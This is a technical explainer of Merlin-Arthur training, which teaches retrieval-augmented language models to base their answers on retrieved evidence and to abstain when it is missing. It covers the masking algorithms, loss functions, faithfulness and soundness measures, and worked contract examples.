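# Training retrieval-augmented generators to rely on evidence with masked and adversarial versions of their passages

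## Why a generator can ignore its passages, and the terms for measuring it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches text from a collection of documents and gives it to a language model, which then writes an answer to a question. It is useful mainly for facts that no model learned in training, such as the terms of one company's contracts. A known weakness is that nothing in the method forces the answer to depend on the text. The model can answer correctly without using the text, and it can write an equally fluent answer when the text is irrelevant to the question.

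One remedy is to train the model on three versions of each document: the original, a version that keeps the deciding evidence, and a version that hides it. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2026) proposed this method, called Merlin-Arthur training, in *Bounding Hallucinations*. Team member Parcalabescu later extended the experiments for Aleph Alpha, the company where the team did much of the work, in an article also called *Bounding Hallucinations*.

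### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name and basic design of retrieval-augmented generation in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and used an encoder to turn each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. A second encoder turns the question into a vector, and the retriever returns the handful of chunks whose vectors match it best. The generator, a language model, receives the question joined to the retrieved text (the context) and writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

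Such a system draws on a document index, which people can read, correct and replace, and on parametric knowledge, which is whatever the generator's weights retain from earlier training. Both contribute to the answer, and the output does not show which one supplied a given word. When a system built by Lewis and colleagues wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, one retrieved document strongly influenced the start of the title, but the choice of document hardly mattered for the rest. The generator could finish the title from its parametric knowledge, and did so when they ran it with no documents.

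They also reported that on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer. They counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy text from a passage, which would score zero in these cases. Some of the answers may have come from clues in the documents, so the figure does not measure memory alone. Still, a user who wants to know what the documents say has reason to worry about a system that gives answers the documents don't contain.

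### Three routes to a right answer

Parcalabescu distinguishes three ways a generator can reach a correct answer. It can read the context, remember the answer from training, or follow a spurious cue, which is a feature that happens to occur with the right answer but does not support it.

Spurious cues are easy to miss. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from HotpotQA, a set of questions that are each meant to require facts from two paragraphs. The question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A model is supposed to identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut and then look up his best-known satire. But the context mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can pick out that novel without working out who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Such shortcuts can account for a large part of a score.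 *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) estimated that XLNet, a large model of the time, got only 18 of its 72 points on HotpotQA by combining facts. XLNet is old, but the shortcuts are in the questions, which researchers still use to train and test models.

In Parcalabescu's example, a buyer discovers that delivered goods are defective and reports this to the supplier in a signed letter 15 working days later. The notice is late because one clause of the contract allows only ten working days. If the retriever misses that clause, it may return only neighbouring clauses, including one that requires notice in writing. The signed letter meets that requirement, so a generator that never learned to check for the deciding evidence is liable to answer that the notice is in time.

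The right response to the incomplete file is abstention, which means answering that the context does not settle the question. The generator does not need to detect that a clause is missing, because judging whether 15 days is too long requires a deadline and the text contains none.

Suppose instead that the generator answers "no, too late" from the same incomplete file, which is correct according to the answer key. It may have learned from other contracts that notice periods tend to be short, or it may have relied on the wording of the question, since people mostly ask whether something is "still in time" when it is late. A generator that had the ten-day clause and compared 15 with ten would give the same answer, and random guessing between yes and no would give it half the time. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, therefore doesn't show how the generator reached them.

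Parcalabescu argues that asking for a citation does not help much, because the model may choose a genuine quotation after it has reached an answer. Answering from memory is fine when training already covers the question, since the retrieved page is then superfluous. It is a problem for documents like the contract, whose contents no model could have memorised.

### Why training rewards the guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace guessing to the way people grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so abstaining never has the higher average score, however small p is. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial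 credit.

Kalai and colleagues propose reducing the incentive to guess by deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average. This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so a model that is 60% sure does better to abstain. They add that retrieval does not remove the problem, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing decisive.

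Like scoring, standard fine-tuning (here, further training on original contexts and their correct answers only) can encourage a model to answer when it should abstain. If every training question has an answer in its context, the model is never trained to abstain and gets no practice in noticing that evidence is absent. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) identified this problem in SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in *Know What You Don't Know*. Because the dataset's first version guaranteed an answer in every paragraph, a model could select the phrase that seemed most related to the question without checking whether the paragraph supported it.

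They then added questions that the paragraph does not answer but for which it contains a tempting wrong answer. On the original set, their best system scored 85.8 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. After training on the new set, the same design scored 66.3 on it, while a system that always abstained would have scored 48.9 and people scored 89.5. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the tempting phrases that the question writers had identified. The written-form clause in the contract example is tempting in the same way. These systems date from 2018, and developers can now include an instruction to abstain in the prompt, but Parcalabescu reports that generators given one still answer without support.

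### Arthur, Merlin and Morgana

Merlin-Arthur training sets up a game with three players. The names Merlin and Arthur come from interactive proofs in complexity theory, where one party tries to convince another that a claim is true. Wäldchen and colleagues applied the idea to image classifiers in 2024, and Deiseroth and colleagues extended it to text.

Arthur is the generator, the model that people would use. Merlin and Morgana are procedures that hide parts of the context, and neither needs training. Merlin hides text so that Arthur stays as likely as possible to answer correctly. In the contract example, it keeps the ten-day clause and removes the clutter around it. Morgana hides text so that Arthur becomes as likely as possible to answer wrongly, which means making both the correct answer and abstention improbable. In the same example, it removes the ten-day clause and keeps the rule about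 written notice. Morgana deliberately creates, for many questions, the kind of gap that occurred by accident when the retriever missed a clause.

Arthur gets the same question and the same kind of document whether Merlin or Morgana prepared the text, with no label to show which. If there were a label, Arthur could ignore the clauses, answering whenever the label was "Merlin" and abstaining whenever it was "Morgana". Without one, always answering does badly on Morgana versions and always abstaining does badly on Merlin versions, so Arthur has to respond to what the text contains to do well on both.

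### What the measures count

The table gives the main measures and applies each of them to the contract, where the correct answer is "no, too late".

| Measure | Definition | In the contract example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of Merlin versions on which Arthur answers correctly | "No, too late" counts. "In time" fails, and so does abstention |
| Soundness | Share of Morgana versions on which Arthur avoids a wrong answer, by abstaining or by being correct | Abstention counts, and so does "no, too late". "In time" fails |
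| Strict soundness | Share of Morgana versions on which Arthur abstains | Only abstention counts |
| Groundedness | Share of versions whose visible text still contains the evidence or the answer, counted separately for Merlin and Morgana | The Merlin version still shows the ten-day clause. The Morgana version does not |
| Faithfulness | Dependence of the answer on the supplied context | If the clause said 20 days, the answer would change to "in time" |

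The two kinds of soundness reflect a change of mind, or at least of emphasis. A soundness figure means little unless the reader knows which definition was used. Deiseroth and colleagues accept a correct answer on a Morgana version because enough evidence sometimes stays visible, particularly late in training, and then the generator is right to answer. Parcalabescu requires abstention, because models memorise benchmarks and the looser definition rewards answers from memory. On a yes-or-no question like the contract one, a generator that tossed a coin would score about 50% on soundness and zero on strict soundness. But strict soundness also penalises a generator that answers correctly from a second mention of the deadline that Morgana overlooked.

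Completeness and soundness also have conditional forms, which count only the questions that Arthur answers correctly with the original context. If Arthur gets the contract question wrong even with every clause in view, the conditional scores exclude the Merlin and Morgana versions of that question. This separates misuse of evidence from a general inability to answer, but it also means that a high conditional score can be based on a small share of the questions.

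Groundedness is a property of the text, regardless of what Arthur then answers. How reliably it can be measured depends on how well the question set marks its evidence. Deiseroth and colleagues use human annotations where these exist and otherwise search the remaining text for the answer string. The search is a rough test. In *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) found that only about 80% of Wikipedia pages and 75% of web pages containing the answer string actually answered the question. For example, one of their questions asks which 1961 film was inspired by a particular wartime campaign in the Aegean. A sentence calling *The Guns of Navarone* a 1961 war film contains the answer but doesn't show that the campaign inspired the film. Searching for the word "no" would be useless for the contract question.

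Faithfulness is the goal, and none of the other measures is identical to it. Together, the completeness and soundness rates give a lower bound on how much information the answers take from the context.

Faithfulness is also distinct from truth. If the parties amended the contract last year to allow 20 working days, but the retriever returned the old clause, the answer "No, too late" would be faithful to the context but false. A generator that ignored the clause and guessed "in time" would be unfaithful even though its answer was correct. Deiseroth and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to rely on its sources will therefore treat misinformation in them as proof. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. Deiseroth and colleagues use it for any answer, except an abstention, that the context does not support, so a true answer from memory can count as a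 hallucination.

### The question sets

The preprint uses the first three of the following sets, and Parcalabescu's article adds the other two.

- **SQuAD2.0** combines the original SQuAD questions, each about a single Wikipedia paragraph, with the 53,775 unanswerable ones that Rajpurkar and colleagues collected.
- **HotpotQA**, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, has about 113,000 questions that mostly take two steps across two Wikipedia paragraphs, with the supporting sentences marked. None is unanswerable, so abstention has to be learned from something other than the set's own labels.
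- **TriviaQA** has 95,000 questions by trivia enthusiasts, for which Joshi and colleagues gathered documents automatically afterwards. The retrieval is noisy, as the 75 to 80% figures suggest.
- **2WikiMultihopQA**, by Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, has 192,606 questions built from templates, each with its chain of facts written out. It has no annotated unanswerable questions either.
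- **MuSiQue** has about 25,000 questions of two to four steps, which Trivedi and colleagues assembled from single-step questions to block shortcuts like the Vonnegut one. A larger edition pairs answerable questions with unanswerable counterparts.

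## How the supportive and adversarial versions of a passage are made

Merlin and Morgana only choose which units of a passage to hide. Unlike attacks that insert false statements into a context, they add no text, so both versions consist of words that the retriever returned.

Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues judge a selection by how far it moves Arthur's answer probabilities towards the procedure's goal, so nobody has to mark the evidence in the documents. But the procedures need the reference answer, so they can run only during training and testing.

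### Too many selections to try

Trying every possible selection to find the best one is practical only for short passages. If three of five sentences must be removed, there are ten selections, and Arthur could process each in turn. With forty sentences, as Parcalabescu notes, there are more than a trillion possible selections. Requiring that exactly 24 of the forty (60%) be removed still leaves about 63 billion, which would take two years to search for a single question at a thousand selections per second. The result would also go out of date at the next training step, because training changes Arthur and therefore which selection helps or misleads it most.

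### Hiding one unit at a time

To avoid the search, the team used AtMan (short for "attention manipulation"), a method for finding which parts of an input affect a model's output. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) illustrate it in *AtMan* with the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", which the model should continue with "fries". With the whole prompt visible, the model gave "fries" a probability of about 18%. They then suppressed one token at a time and reran the model each time. Suppressing "burgers" had the largest effect, cutting the probability to less than one in a million. The method needs one run for each unit suppressed, so testing a forty-sentence context one sentence at a time takes forty runs.

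The hiding happens inside the model, in a step called attention. Nearly all current language models process text in layers, and in each layer attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model computes an attention score for every pair of tokens. It converts each token's scores into weights that add up to one, then mixes information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. To hide a token, the method forces its weight to zero:

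Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + C + H) V

Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) are matrices that the model computes from the text, with one row per token. QKᵀ/√d gives the attention scores, where d is the length of a key. Softmax replaces every score s in a row with e^s and divides by the row's total, which produces the weights. C and H are masks:

- C is the ordinary causal mask. Its entry in row i and column j is −∞ if token j comes after token i, and zero otherwise, so no token receives information from later ones.
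- H is the extra mask. Its entry is −∞ if token j is one of the hidden tokens, and zero otherwise.

Adding −∞ to an attention score makes its weight zero, because e^−∞ is zero. If a token's attention scores for three earlier tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are .67, .24 and .09. If the procedure hides the first of the three, the other two get weights of .73 and .27, and the hidden token contributes nothing.

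AtMan's 2023 version only weakened a suppressed token, multiplying its attention scores by 0.1, which in this example would leave the token with a weight of .25. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues found that complete masking gave worse explanations, but they tested this on images, where information about one object is spread over many patches. Complete masking is better suited to Merlin and Morgana, which have a different purpose. If the ten-day clause kept some weight in a Morgana version, Arthur could still use it, and that version would not be free of the evidence.

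There is decent evidence that AtMan can locate an answer in a text. On SQuAD, with the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, an average of 73.7% of the importance that AtMan assigned fell on the annotated answer, compared with 72.7% for the best rival method. The rival was gradient-based, meaning that it works backwards through the network to estimate how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. AtMan's lead in precision is tiny, but it has the practical advantage of needing less than half the memory. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues give another reason for avoiding gradients, which is that gradients measure the response to very small changes, whereas the game depends on the effect of removing a sentence.

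A demonstration in the 2023 paper is closer to the present use. The team split an employment contract of about 500 tokens into about fifty chunks and hid each in turn. For a question about hourly pay, the chunk stating the wage stood out. When they asked which country the contract involved, the answer was "United States" and the reference to the laws of Michigan stood out. A search for the answer string would have missed that reference. When they asked how many wheels a bike has, no part of the contract stood out, because the method cannot rank chunks when the model answers from parametric knowledge.

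### From single deletions to two versions

The masking algorithm starts from a question, its context, the correct answer and a masking ratio x.

1. Split the context into N units and set k, the number to hide, to x × N.
2. Hide one unit, run Arthur, and record the probability of the correct answer, P(correct), and of an abstention, P(abstain). Restore the unit and do the same for each of the others.
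3. Give each unit a Merlin score, which is P(correct) with that unit hidden.
4. Give each unit a Morgana score, which is 1 − P(correct) − P(abstain) with that unit hidden.
5. Hide the k units with the highest Merlin scores to make the Merlin version. Starting again from the original, hide the k units with the highest Morgana scores to make the Morgana version.

In step 2, the procedure feeds Arthur the reference answer token by token and reads off the probability of each next token, so Arthur doesn't have to generate a full answer.

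This invented example of the algorithm uses the question about the defective delivery, where the buyer gave notice by signed letter after 15 working days and the correct answer is "no, too late". The retriever has returned five sentences.

| Hidden sentence | P(correct), Merlin's score | P(abstain) | Morgana's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1: Notice of a defect must be in writing. | .82 | .05 | .13 |
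| s2: The buyer shall inspect goods on delivery. | .78 | .05 | .17 |
| s3: The buyer must give notice within ten working days of discovering a defect. | .15 | .25 | .60 |
| s4: Invoices fall due after 30 days. | .84 | .04 | .12 |
| s5: Saturdays do not count as working days. | .70 | .10 | .20 |

With x = 0.6, k is 3. Merlin hides s4, s1 and s2, which leaves the deadline and the note on how to count working days. Morgana hides s3, s5 and s2, which leaves a rule about written notice, which the buyer met, and a 30-day period unrelated to defects. Both could lead a careless reader to answer "in time".

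The algorithm doesn't use Arthur's probability on the complete context, since subtracting it from every score would leave their order unchanged. The algorithm also assumes that the sentences with the largest individual effects are the right ones to hide as a group, without testing the effect of hiding three together.

That assumption is reasonable when an answer needs several facts at once. Many HotpotQA questions depend on two supporting sentences, and a model that combines them will do worse if either is missing, so deleting one sentence at a time identifies both. It fails when either of two sentences is enough to answer the question.

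### Evidence stated twice

Suppose s5 instead reads "Notice given more than ten working days after discovery has no effect". The deadline now appears in both s3 and s5. If the procedure hides only one of them, Arthur can still read the deadline in the other, so neither sentence seems to matter. Hiding s1 to s5 one at a time might give P(correct) of .82, .78, .83, .84 and .85, and P(abstain) of .05, .05, .06, .04 and .05.

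Merlin then hides s5, s4 and s3, removing both statements of the deadline. Morgana's scores are .13, .17, .11, .12 and .10, so it hides s2, s1 and s4 and keeps both statements. This reverses the roles of the two versions. The Merlin version does more damage, because training pushes Arthur to answer correctly on Merlin versions. Arthur would learn to answer "no, too late" from a text without a deadline, which is the habit the method is supposed to remove.

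If the small differences in this example had been different, Morgana might have hidden one copy or both, but single deletions provide no basis for doing so. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues recognised this problem in 2023 and wrote that suppressing single tokens would often fail when the input is redundant. They therefore suppressed similar tokens together. Whenever they suppressed one token, they also suppressed those whose vectors had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. This clearly improved the results on images.

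The selection rule in the Merlin-Arthur preprint has no such step. Treating sentences as units helps with repetition within a sentence but not across sentences, and a retriever that returns several passages on the same subject will often return the same fact more than once. Re-ranking the remaining sentences after each deletion would help Morgana only if it hid one copy of a fact early enough, after which the other copy would stand out. Hiding 24 of 40 sentences this way would take 684 runs for each procedure, instead of 40 for both.

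### When Morgana has no wrong answers left to find

A different problem appears as training succeeds and Arthur learns to abstain when the deadline is missing. With the original five sentences, hiding s1 to s5 one at a time might now give P(correct) of .97, .96, .02, .98 and .95, and P(abstain) of .02, .03, .97, .01 and .03. Hiding s3 still has a large effect, but it moves Arthur from the correct answer to an abstention, and Morgana's score counts neither outcome.

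The Morgana scores are .01, .01, .01, .01 and .02. Morgana therefore hides s5 and also hides two of the other four sentences, chosen by score differences too small to show at two decimal places. If those differences are effectively random, the deadline stays visible half the time, in which case Arthur is right to answer.

Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues report that late in training, Morgana runs out of workable strategies and its masks "increasingly resemble uninformed guesses". If they had rewarded only abstention on Morgana versions, Arthur could have learned to abstain whenever anything was missing.

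The masks can also be poor at the start of training, because the ranking reflects what Arthur currently depends on, which may have little to do with the evidence. In the preprint's SQuAD examples, Merlin's masks before training often removed the decisive evidence, while Morgana's often failed to hide it. After training, Merlin reliably kept the text that supported the answer. There are only a handful of these examples, but they are consistent with how the method works. Morgana is probably most useful midway through training, when Arthur depends on the evidence but still makes mistakes without it.

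Parcalabescu's article describes a Morgana that would behave differently from the preprint's. In the article, Merlin and Morgana share one ranking of sentences by how much Arthur's probability of the correct answer falls when each is hidden. Merlin hides sentences from the bottom and Morgana from the top. The preprint uses two separate scores, as in the algorithm above.

In the table's example, the two descriptions give the same versions. They always do when P(abstain) is the same whichever sentence is hidden, because Morgana's order is then the reverse of Merlin's. The versions differ when hiding a sentence makes Arthur abstain. With the trained Arthur, the single ranking puts s3 first by a wide margin, so Morgana keeps hiding the deadline after Arthur has begun to guess on the preprint's version.

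The single ranking fits the article's strict soundness better, which rests on the assumption that abstention is the right response to a Morgana version. But a Morgana that uses only P(correct) cannot distinguish a deletion that makes Arthur abstain from one that makes it answer wrongly, so it no longer searches specifically for hallucinations. Parcalabescu doesn't mention the difference. The article may simplify the method for a general audience, or the team may have changed it. Soundness figures from the article and the preprint may therefore come from different adversaries as well as different definitions.

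### How much to hide

Parcalabescu explains that Morgana leaves the decisive sentence in place if the procedures hide too little, and that Merlin removes it if they hide too much. In the five-sentence example, x = 0.2 would let Morgana remove the deadline but leave Merlin's version almost as cluttered as the original. At x = 0.8, Merlin could keep only one sentence, when the question needs two.

Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues plotted the probability that Arthur gives the correct answer against the share of the context hidden, with one curve for Merlin's masks and one for Morgana's. The curves must meet at both ends, because both versions are the original context when nothing is hidden and empty when all of it is hidden. In between, the gap shows how much it matters which units are hidden, apart from how much text is removed.

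Before training, Arthur falls back on its parametric knowledge when almost all of the context is masked, and the correct answer can become more likely again even though the evidence is gone. At moderate masking ratios, Morgana leaves text that points towards a wrong answer. Near x = 1, it has to mask most of that text too, so nothing competes with Arthur's parametric knowledge. Arthur can answer without the evidence because the question sets ask about public facts, many of them from Wikipedia, and not about something like a private contract.

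A very high ratio would therefore be a bad test of whether Arthur uses its context, because it removes the misleading text along with the evidence. The team chose 0.6. At that ratio each procedure hides 60% of the units, so at least a fifth of the units must be hidden by both, as s2 is in the example.

Using the same ratio for both also keeps the amount of missing text from revealing who prepared a version. Parcalabescu mentions that the rate can instead be worked out separately for each sample. That could suit contexts whose evidence takes up very different amounts of space, but Arthur might learn to tell Merlin's versions from Morgana's if their rates differed.

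### Tokens or sentences, masks or dots

Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues found that token and sentence masks led to similar training curves and similar final accuracy, completeness and soundness, although token masks can in principle isolate the evidence more precisely. Sentence masks gave higher groundedness. The team attributes this to the smaller number of possible selections, which makes a selection more likely to include the sentence that holds the evidence.

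Masking individual tokens also makes the redundancy problem worse. Hiding only "ten" in "within ten working days" removes the deadline, but hiding only "working" or "days" changes little, because the neighbouring words suggest what is missing. A token-level Merlin can also keep the words of an answer while hiding the sentence that gives them meaning, and a groundedness check that searches for the answer string would accept the result.

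Using sentences is also much faster. The team made no special effort to speed up the masking and reported the following times per training step on SQuAD.

| Model | Standard fine-tuning | Added by sentence masks | Added by token masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 s | 3 s | 22 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 s | 6 s | 55 s |
| Qwen3-4B | 13 s | 8 s | 68 s |

Making sentence masks adds 50 to 62% to the time of a training step, while making token masks adds roughly 400 to 550%. Parcalabescu says the team trained for at most 200 steps. For the 4B model, 200 steps of standard fine-tuning would take about 43 minutes. Sentence masks would add 27 minutes and token masks nearly four hours. The final results are so similar that there is little reason to use token masks unless the evidence is shorter than a sentence.

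The team also compared attention masking with string masking, which replaces the hidden text with a placeholder such as "…". Training was similar with both. The argument for attention masking is that it introduces no artificial symbol and leaves every remaining token in its original position. A retriever that misses a clause leaves no placeholder, so it would be useless for a model to learn to abstain when it sees one.

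Attention masking leaves its own trace because the position numbers jump where the hidden sentence stood. A clause that the retriever never returned leaves no such jump. The similar training curves suggest that neither kind of trace matters much during training, but they do not show whether Arthur has come to rely on one, because every Merlin and Morgana version contains gaps of the same kind.

### Agreement with exhaustive search

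Parcalabescu writes that the team checked AtMan's selections against an exhaustive search and that the two agree closely, and refers readers to the paper for the measurements. Neither the preprint's first version, from December 2025, nor its January 2026 revision contains those measurements. The article also covers a 32-billion-parameter model and two question sets that the January revision lacks, so Parcalabescu may be referring to a later manuscript. The preprint does report that hiding the top k units reliably moves Arthur's answers in the intended directions, which is evidence that the selections work, but not that they are close to the best available.

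Comparing the single-deletion approximation with an exhaustive search would take little compute for short passages. Hiding six of ten sentences allows 210 selections, and hiding nine of fifteen allows 5,005. An exhaustive search is infeasible for forty sentences, so the team could have checked agreement only on shorter passages, where the approximation is least needed. Short passages are also less likely to repeat their evidence than a context assembled from several documents, and single deletions work least well when evidence is repeated.

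If Merlin misses a more helpful selection, Arthur answers fewer Merlin versions correctly, and completeness comes out too low. If Morgana misses a selection that would have produced a wrong answer, that answer isn't counted, and soundness comes out too high. Parcalabescu argues that the quality of the approximation matters little for the guarantee, because a poor selection can only make the guaranteed share of information smaller, but this holds only for Merlin.

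## How the generator is trained on the three versions

Merlin-Arthur training keeps the design of the language model but changes two parts of standard fine-tuning: the contexts that Arthur receives and the loss, which is the number that training reduces. In standard fine-tuning, the loss is higher when Arthur assigns a lower probability to the correct answer given the original context. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues add one term for the Merlin version and another for the Morgana version.

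### One training step

1. Take a batch of questions with their contexts and correct answers, and run the masking algorithm on each context with Arthur as it currently is. Arthur's parameters stay fixed during this pass.
2. Give Arthur each question three times, with the original context, the Merlin version and the Morgana version. The prompt always tells Arthur to answer only if the answer is in the context and to write "Reject" otherwise.
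3. Calculate a loss for each version and add the three together, using fixed weights.
4. Change Arthur's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the total, then go on to the next batch.

With the weights from the January 2026 revision of the preprint, the total loss for one question is:

L = 0.25 × CE(original, correct) + 0.5 × CE(Merlin, correct) + 0.25 × M

M = ½ × [CE(Morgana, correct) + CE(Morgana, abstain)]

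CE stands for cross-entropy. If we treat a whole answer as one outcome, CE is −ln P, where P is the probability that Arthur gives that answer. It is 0 when P is 1, 0.69 when P is .50 and 4.6 when P is .01. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural.

In the contract example, suppose Arthur gives "no, too late" a probability of .80 with all five sentences visible and .88 on the Merlin version. On the Morgana version, which lacks the deadline, it gives .10 to "no, too late", .20 to abstention and .70 to "in time". The cross-entropies are 0.22 for the original and 0.13 for the Merlin version, and M = (2.30 + 1.61)/2 ≈ 1.96. The total is about 0.61, of which 0.49 comes from the Morgana version. A version's weight alone is therefore a poor guide to its influence on any one step, which also depends on Arthur's mistakes.

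The algorithm uses all three versions in this loss without checking whether the Merlin version still contains the evidence or whether the Morgana version lacks it. Training therefore includes the faulty Merlin versions that repeated evidence can produce.

There is no obvious good way to filter the versions. Keeping only those on which Arthur already responds well would discard the mistakes it most needs to learn from. To keep only those with the right evidence, someone would have to mark the evidence, which the method is designed to avoid. The team does filter the versions when it reuses them to train the retriever, where the purpose is different.

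### The reported settings

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Loss weights | 0.5 Merlin, 0.25 original, 0.25 Morgana | How much each version counts |
| LoRA rank | 8 | How many parameters training can change |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | The size of each change |
| Batch size | 128 questions | How many questions contribute to one change |
| Training steps | 200 | How many changes training makes |
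| Hardware | 64 GPUs | How much of the work runs in parallel |

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small correction to them. A 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has 4.2 million entries. At rank 8, the correction is the product of a 2,048 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 2,048 matrix, so training adjusts only 32,768 numbers.

Arthur trains on 25,600 questions, in 200 steps of 128 questions each, which is less than a quarter of HotpotQA. Such a short run probably does more to change when Arthur answers than to teach it new facts.

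The preprint's first version, from December 2025, weighted the three terms equally. The team chose the later weights after a few trial runs with different values. The change doubled Merlin's weight relative to Morgana's, which makes Arthur more likely to answer.

### The incentive to check the evidence

Parcalabescu explains the incentive with a simple scoring scheme. Arthur gets points for answering correctly on the original and Merlin versions and for abstaining on the Morgana version. With the January weights as the points, three policies earn the following scores.

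| Policy | Original | Merlin | Morgana | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Check the evidence, then answer or abstain | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The table assumes that every original context contains the evidence, that Arthur can use evidence when it is there, and that the masking works. Standard fine-tuning gives the original context all the weight, so always answering would score 1, the same as checking for evidence first. The two policies score differently here only because Morgana's context has a quarter of the weight.

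The scheme is easier to understand than the loss but differs from it. The loss depends on probabilities, and on a Morgana version the correct answer also lowers it. If Arthur has memorized the answer, it can therefore reduce the Morgana term without checking anything.

### Two accepted answers on a Morgana version

Write p for the probability that Arthur gives the correct answer on a Morgana version, and r for the probability that it abstains. Then

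M = −½ (ln p + ln r) = −½ ln(p × r)

Because p and r cannot add up to more than one, their product is largest when both are one half. M is then at its minimum, −½ ln ¼, or 0.693 nats. If Arthur abstains with probability .99 and gives the correct answer with probability .01, M is −½ (ln .99 + ln .01), or about 2.31.

The table compares M with the loss that Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, used for images. Theirs is −ln(p + r), the negative logarithm of the total probability of the two acceptable responses. (The printed formula has a misplaced bracket, but the text makes the sum clear.)

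| P(correct) | P(abstain) | P(wrong) | M (preprint) | −ln(p + r) (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| .01 | .99 | 0 | 2.31 | 0 |
| .99 | .01 | 0 | 2.31 | 0 |
| .30 | .50 | .20 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| .10 | .10 | .80 | 2.30 | 1.61 |

Under the preprint's term, an Arthur that almost always abstains gets about the same loss as one that answers wrongly 80% of the time, which is odd for a method meant to teach abstention. Once Arthur reliably abstains on a text without the deadline, M pushes probability back to "no, too late", although the text no longer supports that answer.

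Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues allow both targets because masking may leave enough evidence visible, which is also why they count correct answers towards soundness. But M uses the same targets whether or not the Morgana version still contains the deadline. If the deadline is still there, half of M pushes Arthur to abstain when it should answer. If it isn't, half of M pushes Arthur to answer when it should abstain.

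However, M can reward recall from memory. If the question is about a well-known fact, Arthur can lower the loss by raising p without any evidence in the context. This is a real possibility with question sets built from Wikipedia. With a private contract, Arthur has nothing to recall, but M still pushes it to put half of its probability on answers. If "yes" and "no" are equally common among the correct answers and the remaining text gives no clue, Arthur minimizes its average loss by abstaining with probability ½ and giving each answer probability ¼.

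Abstention is still the most probable response in that case. A system that always writes its most probable response would abstain every time, while one that samples responses according to their probabilities would be wrong a quarter of the time. For open-ended questions, the half of the probability that goes to answers is spread over many possibilities, so abstention leads by a wider margin. For a memorised fact, the loss is lowest when recalling the answer and abstaining are equally probable. The term should therefore work better on private documents than on the public facts in the benchmarks.

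The problem is less severe for the unanswerable questions in SQuAD2.0, because their correct answer is itself "Reject", so both halves of M push Arthur towards abstention. The common practice of averaging cross-entropy over an answer's tokens also reduces the problem. Suppose the correct answer has five tokens, "Reject" has one, and only the choice of the first token is uncertain. Averaging then divides the penalty for a low p by five, so the loss is lowest when abstention is five times as likely as the answer, rather than equally likely. The 2.31 figure applies to the simplified case in which each answer is a single outcome.

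### Comparison with the 2024 loss

The 2024 loss does not penalize an Arthur that always abstains on Morgana versions. *Active Learning with Partial Feedback* (2018) describes the same property in a different setting. If a photograph is labeled only "dog" and a classifier puts all its probability on dog breeds, this kind of loss is zero however the classifier divides the probability among them.

The drawback of that tolerance is that training can settle on a single acceptable outcome. *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* (2023) proves that, for a simple classifier, training with this loss is "winner-take-all". Each update favours the acceptable outcomes in proportion to their current probabilities, so the one that starts with the highest probability ends up with all of it. The proof does not cover large language models, but the same formula applies to the outcome probabilities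 here.

Suppose that before training, Arthur's response to a Morgana version has a .30 probability of being correct, .02 of being an abstention and .68 of being wrong. The model computes a score for each outcome and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. The slope of the loss gives the size of the push on each score. The 2024 loss pushes up the score for the correct answer by .64 and the score for abstention by only .04. M pushes up the correct answer's score by .20 and abstention's by .48.

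So M is much better at teaching abstention to a model that hardly ever abstains, as is true of many generators at the start of training. The 2024 loss would mostly teach such a model to recall more. Later in training, the 2024 loss has the advantage because, unlike M, it doesn't penalise confident abstention.

M's effect on ordinary questions should be small. Suppose Morgana fails to hide the evidence, so her versions look just like the others. Arthur then has to respond to all three versions in the same way. The correct answer carries 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.125 of the total weight and abstention carries the remaining 0.125, so the loss is lowest when Arthur answers correctly 87.5% of the time and abstains 12.5% of the time.

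### Rewarding only abstention

Parcalabescu also describes training Arthur with reinforcement learning. Merlin and Morgana work as before, but Arthur now writes its own answers. It earns a reward for correct answers on the original and Merlin versions, but only for abstaining on the Morgana version, so a correct answer from memory earns nothing there. The team used this method to train the 30-billion-parameter model it later tested on German legal case files.

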